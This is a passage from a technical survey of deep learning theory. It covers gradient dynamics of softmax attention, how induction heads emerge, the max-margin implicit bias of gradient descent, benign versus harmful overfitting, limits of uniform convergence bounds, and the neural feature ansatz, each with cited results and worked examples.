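Min and colleagues found that changing the labels of the examples in a prompt often does little harm to a language model's answers. This finding, which Zhang, Frei and Bartlett cite, is harder to reconcile with either version, because a gradient step on wrong labels should push the answers in the wrong direction. Min and colleagues suggest that the model uses the examples mainly to identify which labels are possible and what the inputs look like, so that it can apply what it learned in training.

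That explanation fits familiar tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, better than it fits numerical regression, where the labels are the only source of information about the function. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 can do regression from examples in the prompt without further training. They must therefore use the labels, but many algorithms besides gradient descent could do that.

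## Softmax attention that learns to select tokens

A softmax attention layer can learn to select a token by giving it nearly all the attention weight. The gradient shrinks as this happens, which makes softmax attention harder to analyse than linear attention. Most theorems about softmax attention simplify the transformer heavily.

### A gradient that fades

Let s₁, …, s_T be the softmax weights for the scores a₁, …, a_T, and let γᵢ be the output the layer would produce if token i had all the weight. The actual output is the weighted average f = Σᵢ sᵢγᵢ, and

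∂f/∂aᵢ = sᵢ(γᵢ − f).

If a larger output lowers the loss, training raises the scores of tokens with above-average values. The derivatives with respect to the scores are all zero when every token has the same value or when one token has all the weight.

Suppose two tokens have values that differ by 1, and gradient flow on −f changes the gap between their scores. If the better token's score starts 2 below the other's, the scores become equal after about 11 units of time. If it starts 10 below, this takes about 22,000 units.

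With three tokens, training can permanently select the wrong one. Let the scores be −p, 0 and p for a single weight p, and the values 2, 0 and 1. From any start with p above about 1.005, gradient flow sends p to infinity, where the loss has a spurious minimum. The output rises to 1, although sending p to minus infinity would bring it to 2. When p is large, the token with value 2 has even less weight than the token with value 0, so the gradient mainly depends on how weight is split between the tokens with values 0 and 1.

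*Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers* (2024) compares softmax attention with a version that scores tokens by a Gaussian function of the distance between query and key. Only the query matrix is trained. If the model is large enough relative to the data and some other conditions hold, gradient descent reaches a global minimum with the Gaussian version but can fail to do so with softmax. In one example, the gradient vanishes with only one head and one sequence of two tokens. The other weights are frozen in that example, so it does not show that training all the weights would fail. Lazy-regime theorems avoid the problem because they cover training in which the weights stay near their initial values.

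### The widest margin

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, determined the direction the attention weights take as they grow. In their model, token t has the score kₜ·p, where kₜ is its key and p is a trainable vector. The output weights are fixed, the labels are 1 or −1, and γₜ is token t's value multiplied by the label. The loss can be any smooth, strictly decreasing function of the product of the output and the label.

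More weight on the best token always lowers this loss, so p grows without bound. Its direction tends to that of the shortest vector p with

p·(k_chosen − kₜ) ≥ 1

for every other token t in every input. This is the problem that a support vector machine, a classical classifier, solves to separate two classes with the widest margin.

This happens because a competing token has a weight of roughly e^(−p·(k_chosen − kₜ)), so the competitors with the smallest margin dominate the gradient. For example, suppose the differences between the chosen key and two competitors' keys are (1, 0) and (0, 2). Under gradient flow, the first coordinate of p grows like log t and the second like ½ log t, so p approaches the direction of (1, ½). The vector (1, ½) is also the shortest one that satisfies both margin constraints, p·(1, 0) ≥ 1 and p·(0, 2) ≥ 1.

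How much Tarzanagh and colleagues proved depends on the data:

- With one training input whose other tokens all have the same value, the direction converges to the widest margin for the best token from any start.
- With several such inputs, they proved only that p grows without bound. The restriction to one input for the direction is necessary in general.
- With arbitrary values, p converges to the direction for a *locally optimal* choice of tokens if it starts long enough and close enough to that direction. Locally optimal means that each chosen token has a higher value than the competitors with the smallest margin. In the three-token example, the token with value 1 is locally optimal.

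When the output weights are also trained, the result applies only to the weights that minimise the loss under size limits that are gradually relaxed. Gradient descent might not follow these minimisers. The next section discusses max-margin biases in networks without attention.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a vision transformer's attention concentrated on fewer image patches as its attention weights grew. This fits the theory but does not test the predicted direction.

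### How gradient descent finds a token's parent

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If A was followed by B and the prompt ends with another A, it predicts B. This takes two attention layers. The first attaches to each token a copy of the token before it, and the second attends to tokens whose attached copy matches the current token. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proved that gradient descent can find this circuit.

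Each prompt in the data has T symbols from an alphabet of size S. A fixed graph, the same for all prompts, gives each position at most one parent among the earlier positions. Each prompt also has its own random table π of transition probabilities. If a position has a parent, its symbol is drawn from π given the parent's symbol. If not, it is drawn from μ, the long-run distribution of π. The last symbol is instead drawn uniformly at random, and the model has to predict the symbol that follows it under π.

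If every position's parent is the one before it, the prompt is a Markov chain and an induction head solves the task. After "A B A C A B A", the induction head predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, because A was followed by B twice and by C once. Other graphs describe other tasks. For example, in a list of inputs and labels, each label's parent is its input.

The model has two attention layers with one head each and no feedforward layers. Each layer appends its output to the token's vector instead of adding it. Symbols and positions are one-hot vectors, so they are orthogonal. When Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of such models, only three blocks of weights grew. The proof fixes one of them, the output block, at its ideal value and fixes all weights outside the three blocks at zero. This leaves two matrices to train. The T × T matrix A₁ holds the first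 layer's score for each pair of positions, and the second layer uses the S × S matrix A₂ to compare symbols.

A₁ starts at zero and A₂ at a small multiple of the identity. Gradient descent on the population loss trains A₁ first and then A₂.

At the start, each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The gradient favours position j as a target for position i according to

gᵢⱼ = average of π(sᵢ|sⱼ)/μ(sᵢ) − 1,

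where sᵢ and sⱼ are their symbols. If j is the parent of i, this equals the χ² mutual information of the two symbols, a measure of how strongly they depend on each other. For any other j, gᵢⱼ is at most the average of two such measures, one for i and its parent and one for i and j. The second is smaller, because j can carry information about i only through i's parent. (This is the data processing inequality.) The parent's score therefore grows fastest.

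One example is a Markov chain with two symbols. In half of the prompts each symbol repeats with probability 0.9, and in the other half it changes with probability 0.9. Then gᵢⱼ is 0.64 one position back, 0 two positions back and 0.41 three positions back. The softmax increases the previous position's lead until that position has nearly all the weight. Positions without a parent have gᵢⱼ = 0 for all earlier j and keep spreading their attention evenly. In the second stage A₂ grows, and the model learns to match symbols sharply.

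For Markov chains that are long relative to the size of the alphabet, the final loss exceeds its minimum by at most about (log T)/T^(cγ), where c is a constant and γ is small if some transitions are very rare or successive symbols are nearly independent. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of π stays the same when the symbols are relabeled. The trained model also predicts well for tables unlike those in training, as long as no transition is too rare.

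If positions have several parents, trained models use a separate head for each parent. Nichani and colleagues leave the proof of this open, since it would have to show how heads that start out similar come to attend to different parents.

### Training all the layers together

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer model without stages. Each prompt lists items with labels and then repeats one item, and the model has to give that item's label. The items, labels and position vectors are random and have no preferred direction. The model merges the key and query matrices, has no value matrices and starts with all weights at zero.

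With vectors of length D, the model has 28D² weights, but gradient descent on the population loss changes only 19 combinations of them. Rotating all the items leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the expected gradient must have the same symmetry, which few matrices have.

In experiments, only three of the 19 weights became large. The first-layer weight connects each label to the item before it, the second-layer weight connects the query to the label with the matching item, and the output weight copies that label to the output. Training looked almost the same when only these three could change. For this three-weight model, Muşat and colleagues proved that the weights emerge in a fixed order and that the total time grows with the square of the prompt length. Starting the weights at zero partly explains the order, because the second-layer weight has no gradient until the output weight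 is nonzero, and the first-layer weight has none until both of the others are nonzero.

They also trained a standard attention-only transformer with separate key, query and value matrices and random initial weights. It ended with the same structure, plus some noise. There is also evidence that less simplified transformers learn in stages. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on Markov chains in which two-layer transformers first ignored the prompt, then used the frequencies of single symbols, and finally used pairs.

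Lavie and colleagues studied why the copying in the first layer appears abruptly. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data, without following gradient descent. With softmax, the most probable pattern jumps from uniform attention to copying at about 300 training sequences in their example. With linear attention, copying develops gradually. Training with Adam showed the same contrast. The jump occurs as the amount of training data increases, so it does not directly explain sudden changes during a single run.

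*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves the broadest result. It covers a family of tasks that includes recalling pairs, following chains of pairs and matching longer phrases. The transformer can have any number of layers and heads, with separate key, query and value matrices that all train together. The theorem identifies a low-dimensional set of weights that training never leaves if it starts there. Random initial weights lie outside this set, and only experiments show that training approaches it. The theorem also doesn't determine which circuit forms. When several circuits could solve the task, the initial weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each circuit.

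### Attention lags behind the output layer

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) proved in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* that the order of training can determine whether it succeeds. The task is to detect whether an unknown symbol s occurs in a word of any length. The model has one attention head, with a trainable score and a trainable output weight for each of the d symbols.

Both layers have to learn. With uniform attention, a single s in a word of 100 symbols gets 1% of the weight. If its score is 10 points above the others, it gets 99.6%. But the attention layer cannot learn to select s until the output weights differ. The value γᵢ of a token is its symbol's output weight, so if all output weights are equal, the gradient with respect to the attention scores is zero.

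Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that, for any fixed initial output weights, taking one attention step from uniform attention and then training the output layer fails for at least one choice of s. Training only the attention layer or only the output layer also fails.

A three-phase schedule works for every s. First, one output step raises the weight of s above the others. One large attention step then concentrates attention on s, and further output steps reduce the remaining error. For a fixed accuracy, about d log d examples are enough if the last phase uses fresh examples.

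No such theorem covers ordinary joint training here, but in experiments its output layer also moved first. The three-phase schedule did about as well as joint training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, detecting whether a word contains two given symbols, the schedule reached 93% accuracy, against 99% for joint training. That task used four heads, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some may start with output weights that already favour the right symbol.

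### Heads that compete before they specialise

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies how heads come to attend to different positions. In its task, the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some with more influence than others. In a nearly standard one-layer transformer, all the heads first attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. The heads therefore aligned before they separated, as the two ReLU neurons in an earlier section do.

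The proofs concern a regression version in which attention depends only on position, each group is a single position, and the tokens are uncorrelated. The matrices that describe the groups' effects are orthogonal and differ in size. Under gradient flow, heads that start with the same suitable weights all converge to the most influential position and share its effect equally. Heads that start within a small distance ε of each other stay close to this path for a time proportional to log(1/ε).

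When one head stops attending to a position, its value matrix changes before its attention scores do, because its attention is so concentrated that the gradient for the scores is tiny. Until the attention moves, the head's new values cause errors, and the other heads learn opposite values to cancel them. The trained transformers showed the same cancellation.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that the departing head reaches the second position, assuming that the other heads adjust instantly and that the departure has already begun. Their results describe idealised phases, and no single theorem covers a whole run from a random start. The small differences between heads are essential, because in an experiment with exactly identical heads, the model learned only the first pattern.

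### Recovering a teacher at rate 1/T

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can recover both the attention pattern and the value matrix of a teacher model when its own attention and value matrix are trained together. The teacher has D outputs, each of which averages K of the D input positions and applies a linear map, with or without a ReLU. A convolutional layer with average pooling is one such teacher.

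The student merges the key and query matrices into one, starts from zero weights, and computes attention from position alone. The result assumes Gaussian inputs, orthogonal position vectors and large D. After T steps of size η, for large enough T, the excess population loss is of order KD⁴/(ηT), with matching upper and lower bounds.

The loss falls like 1/t rather than exponentially because the softmax gradient fades as training proceeds. If the right positions lead by a score gap g, the misplaced attention is about e^(−g) and the squared-error loss is about e^(−2g). The gradient of the loss with respect to g also shrinks like e^(−2g), so the squared gradient is proportional to the square of the loss. A PL inequality would require the squared gradient to be at least a constant multiple of the loss itself, so none can hold as the loss approaches zero.

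Doubling D multiplies the necessary number of steps by 16 at a fixed step size, or by about 90 if η shrinks with D as the theorem requires. In a test on handwritten digits, the student recovered the pooling pattern of a trained convolutional layer, except for patches at the edge that were almost entirely background.

### Graph search and the benefit of depth

Depth-first search follows the edges of a graph to unvisited vertices and backtracks when the current vertex has no unvisited neighbors. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give the transformer a list of edges, a start and a target, and have it generate the search path one vertex at a time.

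For graphs with N vertices and many edges, a single layer needs a size (heads × width × numerical precision) of at least order N² to do the search, while two layers can do it with a size of order N log N. With k ≥ 3 layers, there are weights that let the transformer check before each move whether some unvisited neighbour leads to the target within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. Each additional layer roughly doubles this distance by joining two stretches of path that the previous layer found, so the limit is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten.

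Weights that achieve this exponential gain exist, but no theorem shows that training finds them. The training theorem covers only two layers, with the first layer and the second layer's value and output matrices held fixed. The second layer uses linear attention, which avoids the fading softmax gradient. The training data consist of one small graph and part of one search path through it, with the vertices relabelled in every possible way.

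Because of this symmetry, if each of the four trainable N × N matrices starts with a single value on its diagonal and a single value off it, it keeps that form throughout training. Gradient flow therefore changes at most eight numbers. From a suitable small initialization, the loss on the worst graph with N vertices falls at least as fast as t^(−(N−1)/N), up to a constant. If all the entries start equal, however, the head responsible for backtracking may never become active.

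The model thus generalises from one graph to all graphs with the same number of vertices. But the fixed parts already contain much of the search algorithm, so training mainly has to connect the right vertices and balance moving forward against backtracking. In a test with 16 vertices, the model soon chose correctly in nearly all situations, but those where a vertex also had an edge back to its parent took about 500 times as long to learn.

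### Simplifications removed so far

| Result | Attention weights | What trains | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarzanagh and colleagues | key and query merged | attention only | any for one input, otherwise near the final direction |
| Nichani and colleagues | merged | first layer, then second | zero, with a small multiple of the identity in the second layer |
| Muşat and colleagues | merged | all weights together | zero |
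| Musat and colleagues | separate | all weights together | inside the invariant set |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | merged | output, attention, output | zero |
| Yüksel and colleagues | one score per position | all weights together | nearly identical heads |
| Zhang and colleagues | merged | all weights together | zero |
| Ma and Sojoudi | merged | second-layer attention only | small and structured |

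The one-layer teacher result no longer requires training in stages. For induction heads, the proof without stages still allows only three weights to be trained. The max-margin theorem and Han and Ghoshdastidar's result for a three-phase schedule apply to finite training sets, while most of the other proofs use the population loss. Some proofs replace orthogonal one-hot tokens with random vectors, but these vectors have no preferred direction, unlike the learned embeddings of a language model.

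None of the results here shows that a multi-layer softmax transformer with separate key and query matrices learns its task from an ordinary random start. Merging the two matrices may also hide behaviour that occurs when they are separate. Han and Ghoshdastidar note that separate matrices change the training dynamics and the implicit bias, and in the linear attention of the previous section, the loss fell in several drops instead of one when the matrices were separate.

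## Which solution gradient descent picks, and whether it generalises

Zero training loss does not guarantee low test error, since a wide network can fit even random labels. Explaining low test error therefore also requires an argument about which of the many perfect fits gradient descent finds.

Take the equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 2, which amounts to one training example with input (1, 2) and label 2. Every point on a line solves it. If gradient descent trains b₁ and b₂ directly from zero, every gradient is a multiple of the input, so training ends at (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Nothing in the loss favours this solution over the others. The preference comes from the algorithm, and researchers call it implicit bias. (Large step sizes add another bias, against sharp minima.)

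### A small start favours sparse solutions

The preference changes when different weights represent the same linear function. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network that computes b·x with bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All the weights start at α, so b starts at zero. Under gradient flow, uᵢ grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the current error times xᵢ, and vᵢ does the opposite. With a single training example this gives

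bᵢ = 2α² sinh(sxᵢ),

where s is proportional to the error added up over time and sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. Training stops once b solves the equation. For b₁ + 2b₂ = 2, the solutions are:

| Initial weights α | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

If α is large, s stays small. For small s, sinh is nearly linear, so b is nearly proportional to the input, as in the lazy regime. If α is small, s must become large, and the exponential growth of sinh makes the coordinate of b with the larger input much larger than the other. The limit (0, 1) is the sparse solution, which also has the smallest sum of absolute values. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for any number of examples, if gradient flow fits the data, it ends at the solution that minimises a certain penalty. This penalty behaves like the sum of squares for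 large α and like the sum of absolute values for small α.

The difference matters when the target is sparse, meaning that the label depends on only r of the d inputs. The smallest-absolute-value solution then needs about r log d examples to generalise, while the smallest-squares solution needs about d. Ignoring constants, with r = 5 and d = 1,000, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000.

The initialisation may have to be extremely small, though. If the input in the example is (1.9, 2) instead of (1, 2), b₁ shrinks only like α^0.1, so bringing it below 0.01 requires an α below 10⁻²⁰. Woodworth and colleagues' general guarantee requires α to be exponentially small. They suggest that this is why the sparse limit has been hard to observe in experiments on related models.

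### Logistic regression finds the widest margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the starting point has no effect on the final direction of a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, provided some linear classifier separates the data perfectly. Let the labels yᵢ be 1 or −1 and write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that w classifies example i correctly if w·zᵢ > 0. The proof is easiest to follow for the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−w·zᵢ), which behaves like the logistic loss once all examples are well classified.

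1. The weights grow without bound. If w* separates the data, its inner product with the negative gradient is the sum of e^(−w·zᵢ)(w*·zᵢ), which is always positive. The gradient is therefore never zero. But gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if every w·zᵢ goes to infinity.
2. The closest examples take over. Suppose the direction of w settles. As w gets longer, the examples with the smallest w·zᵢ dominate the gradient. In the limit, w is a combination of these support vectors with non-negative coefficients.
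3. This property identifies the direction. Let ŵ be the shortest vector with ŵ·zᵢ ≥ 1 for all i, the support vector machine solution from the previous section. Its defining problem is convex, and its optimality conditions are exactly the property in step 2.

To show that the direction does settle, Soudry and colleagues proved that, for almost every data set,

w(t) = ŵ log t + a bounded remainder.

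Logarithmic growth is consistent with the gradient. At w = ŵ log t, each support vector's term in the gradient has a factor of e^(−log t) = 1/t, and ŵ log t grows at the rate ŵ/t, which also scales as 1/t.

The error in the direction therefore shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. Halving the direction error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The loss on new data can rise even as the training loss falls, because any example that ŵ misclassifies adds more to that loss as w grows.

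Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although the theorem does not apply to that network. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that improvement came before the network had fitted the training set. At epoch 400, the training error was 0.07% and the validation error was 9.1%, so the validation error fell only 0.2 percentage points over the remaining 3,600 epochs.

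Other optimisers can converge to different classifiers. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam separated the data but did not converge to the classifier with the widest Euclidean margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves margin results for Adam and Muon, using a definition of the margin that allows non-Euclidean norms.

### What carries over to networks

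*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the argument to networks where multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, such as L-layer ReLU networks without biases. The normalised margin is the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) divided by ‖θ‖^L.

Suppose the network already classifies every training example correctly, with an exponential loss below 1. Lyu and Li replace the smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) with log(1/loss), which differs from it by at most log n for n examples. The resulting smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow, and it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. Because this margin is bounded, the direction must eventually change very little relative to the growth of the weights. They deduce that every limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions, which are the first-order conditions for the widest margin. Ji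 and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the direction converges to a single limit. Neither result covers networks with biases or skip connections.

The KKT conditions guarantee the widest margin for a linear classifier but not for a network, because the network's problem is not convex. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two ReLU neurons and the inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled 1. Suppose one neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, while the other starts inactive on both. The inactive neuron never moves. The active one turns towards (0, 1), and the normalised margin tends to 0.125. If each neuron handled one input, the margin would be 0.26. The limit is not even a local maximum of the margin, because making slight use of the second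 neuron would widen it.

With random directions, only about 0.6% of starts meet these conditions. But the shortfall can be arbitrarily large for inputs that point in nearly opposite directions. Vardi and colleagues also found that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the widest margin. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, they found that the limit is at least a local maximum if no neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example.

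### Fitting wrong labels without harm

A wide margin is less obviously useful when some labels are wrong, because the network has to fit those too. Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels perfectly but still has a test error close to the best achievable.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let each input be x = ±μ + z, where the sign of μ is the true label and z is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. Flip 10% of the training labels. One gradient step from zero gives a classifier proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ. With n = 100, d = 100,000 and ‖μ‖ = 10:

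- On a training example, the example's own term in the sum contributes ‖x‖², about 100,000, in favour of its given label. If that label is wrong, the other examples contribute about −8,000, which is far too little to change the result. The classifier fits all 100 labels.
- On a new input, the signal is about 8,000 and the random error about 3,300. The classifier gets the true label wrong only 0.7% of the time.

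In high dimensions, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can memorise a wrong label along a direction that hardly affects its output on any other input. But if ‖μ‖² falls from 100 to 10, the signal on a new input drops to about 800 and the error rate rises to 40%, although the classifier still fits every training label.

In general, memorising wrong labels this way requires d to be well above n‖μ‖², and predicting well requires n‖μ‖⁴ to be well above d. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that the same conditions suffice for a two-layer network of any width with a smoothed leaky ReLU, an activation with a small positive slope for negative inputs. The output weights are fixed, and d must also be at least of order n² log n. Gradient descent then fits all the labels, and the test error is at most

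η + 2e^(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where η is the share of wrong labels, which has to be small, and C is a constant. The main step is to show that the losses on all training examples shrink at about the same rate, so the wrongly labelled ones never dominate the gradient. The weights move far from their starting values, so this is not a lazy-regime result.

### Where overfitting turns harmful

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that the transition between benign and harmful overfitting is sharp and depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended this to ordinary ReLU and flipped labels. Each of their inputs has two patches, one containing ±μ and the other Gaussian noise of variance σ², and a small fraction p of the labels is flipped.

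| Signal strength | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| n‖μ‖⁴ above a constant times σ⁴d | close to zero | at most p + e^(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)) |
| n‖μ‖⁴ below a smaller constant times σ⁴d | close to zero | at least p + 0.1 |

The training loss looks the same in both cases. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) proves that the same condition holds for a task that no linear classifier can solve.

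The main obstacle to applying these theorems is the high dimension they require. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n² is 2.5 billion, while the dimension of each image is 3,072. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) lowers the requirement from about n² log n to order n, but CIFAR-10's dimension is still about 16 times smaller than n. The paper's result also requires training data that a linear classifier can separate.

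In low dimensions, overfitting usually does some harm. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) proved in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* that overfitting is tempered for two-layer networks with one-dimensional input, meaning that the test error is better than guessing but increases with the amount of label noise.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader negative result for smooth functions in any fixed dimension d. If a function fits noisy labels exactly, and its Sobolev norm, which measures the size of the function and its derivatives, is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess error stays above a positive constant however many examples there are. Neighbouring examples are about n^(−1/d) apart, where n is the number of examples. A function this smooth cannot return from a wrong label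 to the correct value over a much shorter distance, so it is wrong on a region of volume about 1/n around that example. A constant fraction of the examples have such a region, so the total volume of these regions does not shrink as n grows.

The theorem covers only a limited range of smoothness, and it applies to a trained network only if training tends to produce functions that are smooth in this sense. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a proof that fitting the training data exactly can be harmless in kernel regression with a well-chosen kernel width.

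### Routes to a bound on test error

In the lazy regime, if the network's output starts at zero, gradient descent finds the function that fits the training data exactly with the smallest norm in the kernel's function space. The square of that norm is yᵀH⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels and H is the kernel matrix. This gives a standard bound on the test error of order √(yᵀH⁻¹y/n), where n is the number of training examples.

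For two inputs 10 degrees apart, yᵀH⁻¹y is 2.1 if both labels are 1 and 57 if they are opposite, so the bound is smaller when similar inputs have similar labels. For random labels, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n, because the eigenvalues of H average ½. The bound is then of order 1 or larger and guarantees nothing, as it should, because random labels can't be predicted from the inputs.

Margin bounds also apply outside the lazy regime. For linear classifiers, the usual bound is of order R/(γ√n), where R is the length of the inputs and γ the margin. In the benign example above, R is about 316 and γ about 28, so the bound is about 1.1, although the classifier is wrong about the true label on only 0.7% of new inputs. The margin comes almost entirely from the noise vectors and would be nearly the same with random labels, so it is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Frei and colleagues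 avoid this problem by calculating how the trained network behaves on new inputs from the assumed distribution, so their result holds only for that distribution. They point out that their bound approaches the noise rate faster than standard margin bounds do.

### The case against uniform convergence

The kernel and margin bounds both rely on uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap between training and test error for all functions in a class at once. The class of all functions a large network can represent is too big for this, because such networks can fit random labels. The usual remedy is a smaller class that contains only functions gradient descent is likely to find.

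Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, proved that uniform convergence bounds can fail even when restricted as tightly as possible, to exactly the classifiers that gradient descent produces. In their examples, every such classifier has a test error below a small ε, but the bound is larger than 1 − ε.

In the linear example without flipped labels, the classifier is wrong on about 0.1% of new inputs. Reversing the noise vector z in every training example while keeping ±μ gives a data set that is just as likely as the original. The classifier gets every example in this new data set wrong, because the memorised terms now count against the correct labels. For a typical data set, some classifier in the class therefore has a training error of 100% and a test error near zero. A uniform convergence bound has to cover this pairing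 of data set and classifier, even though gradient descent would never produce that classifier from that data set.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution. To the objection that, in classical theory, a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds, it replies that learnability concerns all distributions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) develops the case against uniform convergence further, but concedes that uniform convergence bounds may still work when training uses explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

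The theorem also concerns two-sided bounds, which count cases where a classifier does worse on the sample than on new data. A guarantee only has to exclude cases where it does better on the sample. In these examples a one-sided bound over the same class would be small, but only because the class was defined by its low test error, which the bound was supposed to establish.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

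Most generalisation bounds for large language models are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than random guessing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports this for bounds based on classical complexity measures. The same is true of many PAC-Bayes bounds on the weights, which depend on how far training moves a distribution over weights from one chosen in advance.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains bounds that are not vacuous by measuring complexity through a dictionary of the model's internal features instead of its parameters. The loss is in bits per token:

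| Model | Random guessing | Bound | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 14.84 | 7.37 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 13.60 | 6.43 |

These bounds are still far from tight. For GPT-2 Small, the bound of 14.84 bits corresponds to choosing at random among about 29,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the measured loss corresponds to choosing among about 165. With a smaller calibration set (32,000 instead of 200,000), the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

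Generalisation bounds are tighter when only a small part of the model is trained. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) computes certified bounds that are tighter than earlier rigorous ones on a small synthetic data set. It also reports reasonably tight bounds for a hate-speech classifier trained on top of a language model. These bounds do not cover the training of the language model itself.

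Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) made such a prediction for student networks with several layers that learn from a random teacher with the same architecture. The number of examples is comparable to the number of parameters, as in language models that make the best use of their training compute. They calculated the lowest test error any method could achieve and showed that reaching it requires the student's neurons to specialise towards the teacher's. The theory does not describe training, and in their experiments practical algorithms sometimes got stuck at worse solutions.

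## Tests on the representations of practical networks

Some theories predict a trained network's weights and hidden activations in addition to its test error. Several of these predictions have done well on networks much larger than those the proofs cover.

### The neural feature ansatz

Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors of the first-layer neurons. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the total squared weight on one input coordinate. Let M be the average of ggᵀ over the training data, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input (not its weights). Each diagonal entry of M measures how strongly the output responds to one input coordinate.

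Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes the two matrices proportional. Later versions of this neural feature ansatz allow a power s > 0:

WᵀW ∝ Mˢ.

The same relation should hold in deeper layers, with the layer's own input in place of x.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 sets of tabular data. After they subtracted the initial weights, the median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. M can also show what a network relies on. For one network that detected lipstick with 91% accuracy, M highlighted the eyes. Giving everyone in the test photographs the same lips lowered accuracy by 3.7%, and giving them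 the same eyes lowered it by 27%.

For linear networks, the ansatz follows from the conservation law in the first section. If the two layers start balanced, meaning W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, gradient flow keeps them balanced. The output W₂W₁x has the same gradient for every input, so

M = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

which is the ansatz with s = ½. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to L layers, where s is 1/L. They also proved that weight decay of strength λ leads to the same relation from unbalanced starts, because it makes the imbalance shrink like e^(−2λt).

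The ansatz can fail with only two ReLU neurons. Tansley and colleagues take the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the right-angled teacher that gradient flow recovers from almost every start. At the solution, WᵀW is the identity matrix. If all four quadrants are equally likely, M has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it. Its eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, so no positive power of M is proportional to WᵀW. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of WᵀW and M is exactly 1, because each matrix has one value on the diagonal and a smaller one off it. High correlations in experiments therefore do not establish that the two matrices are proportional.

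### An exact relation at convergence

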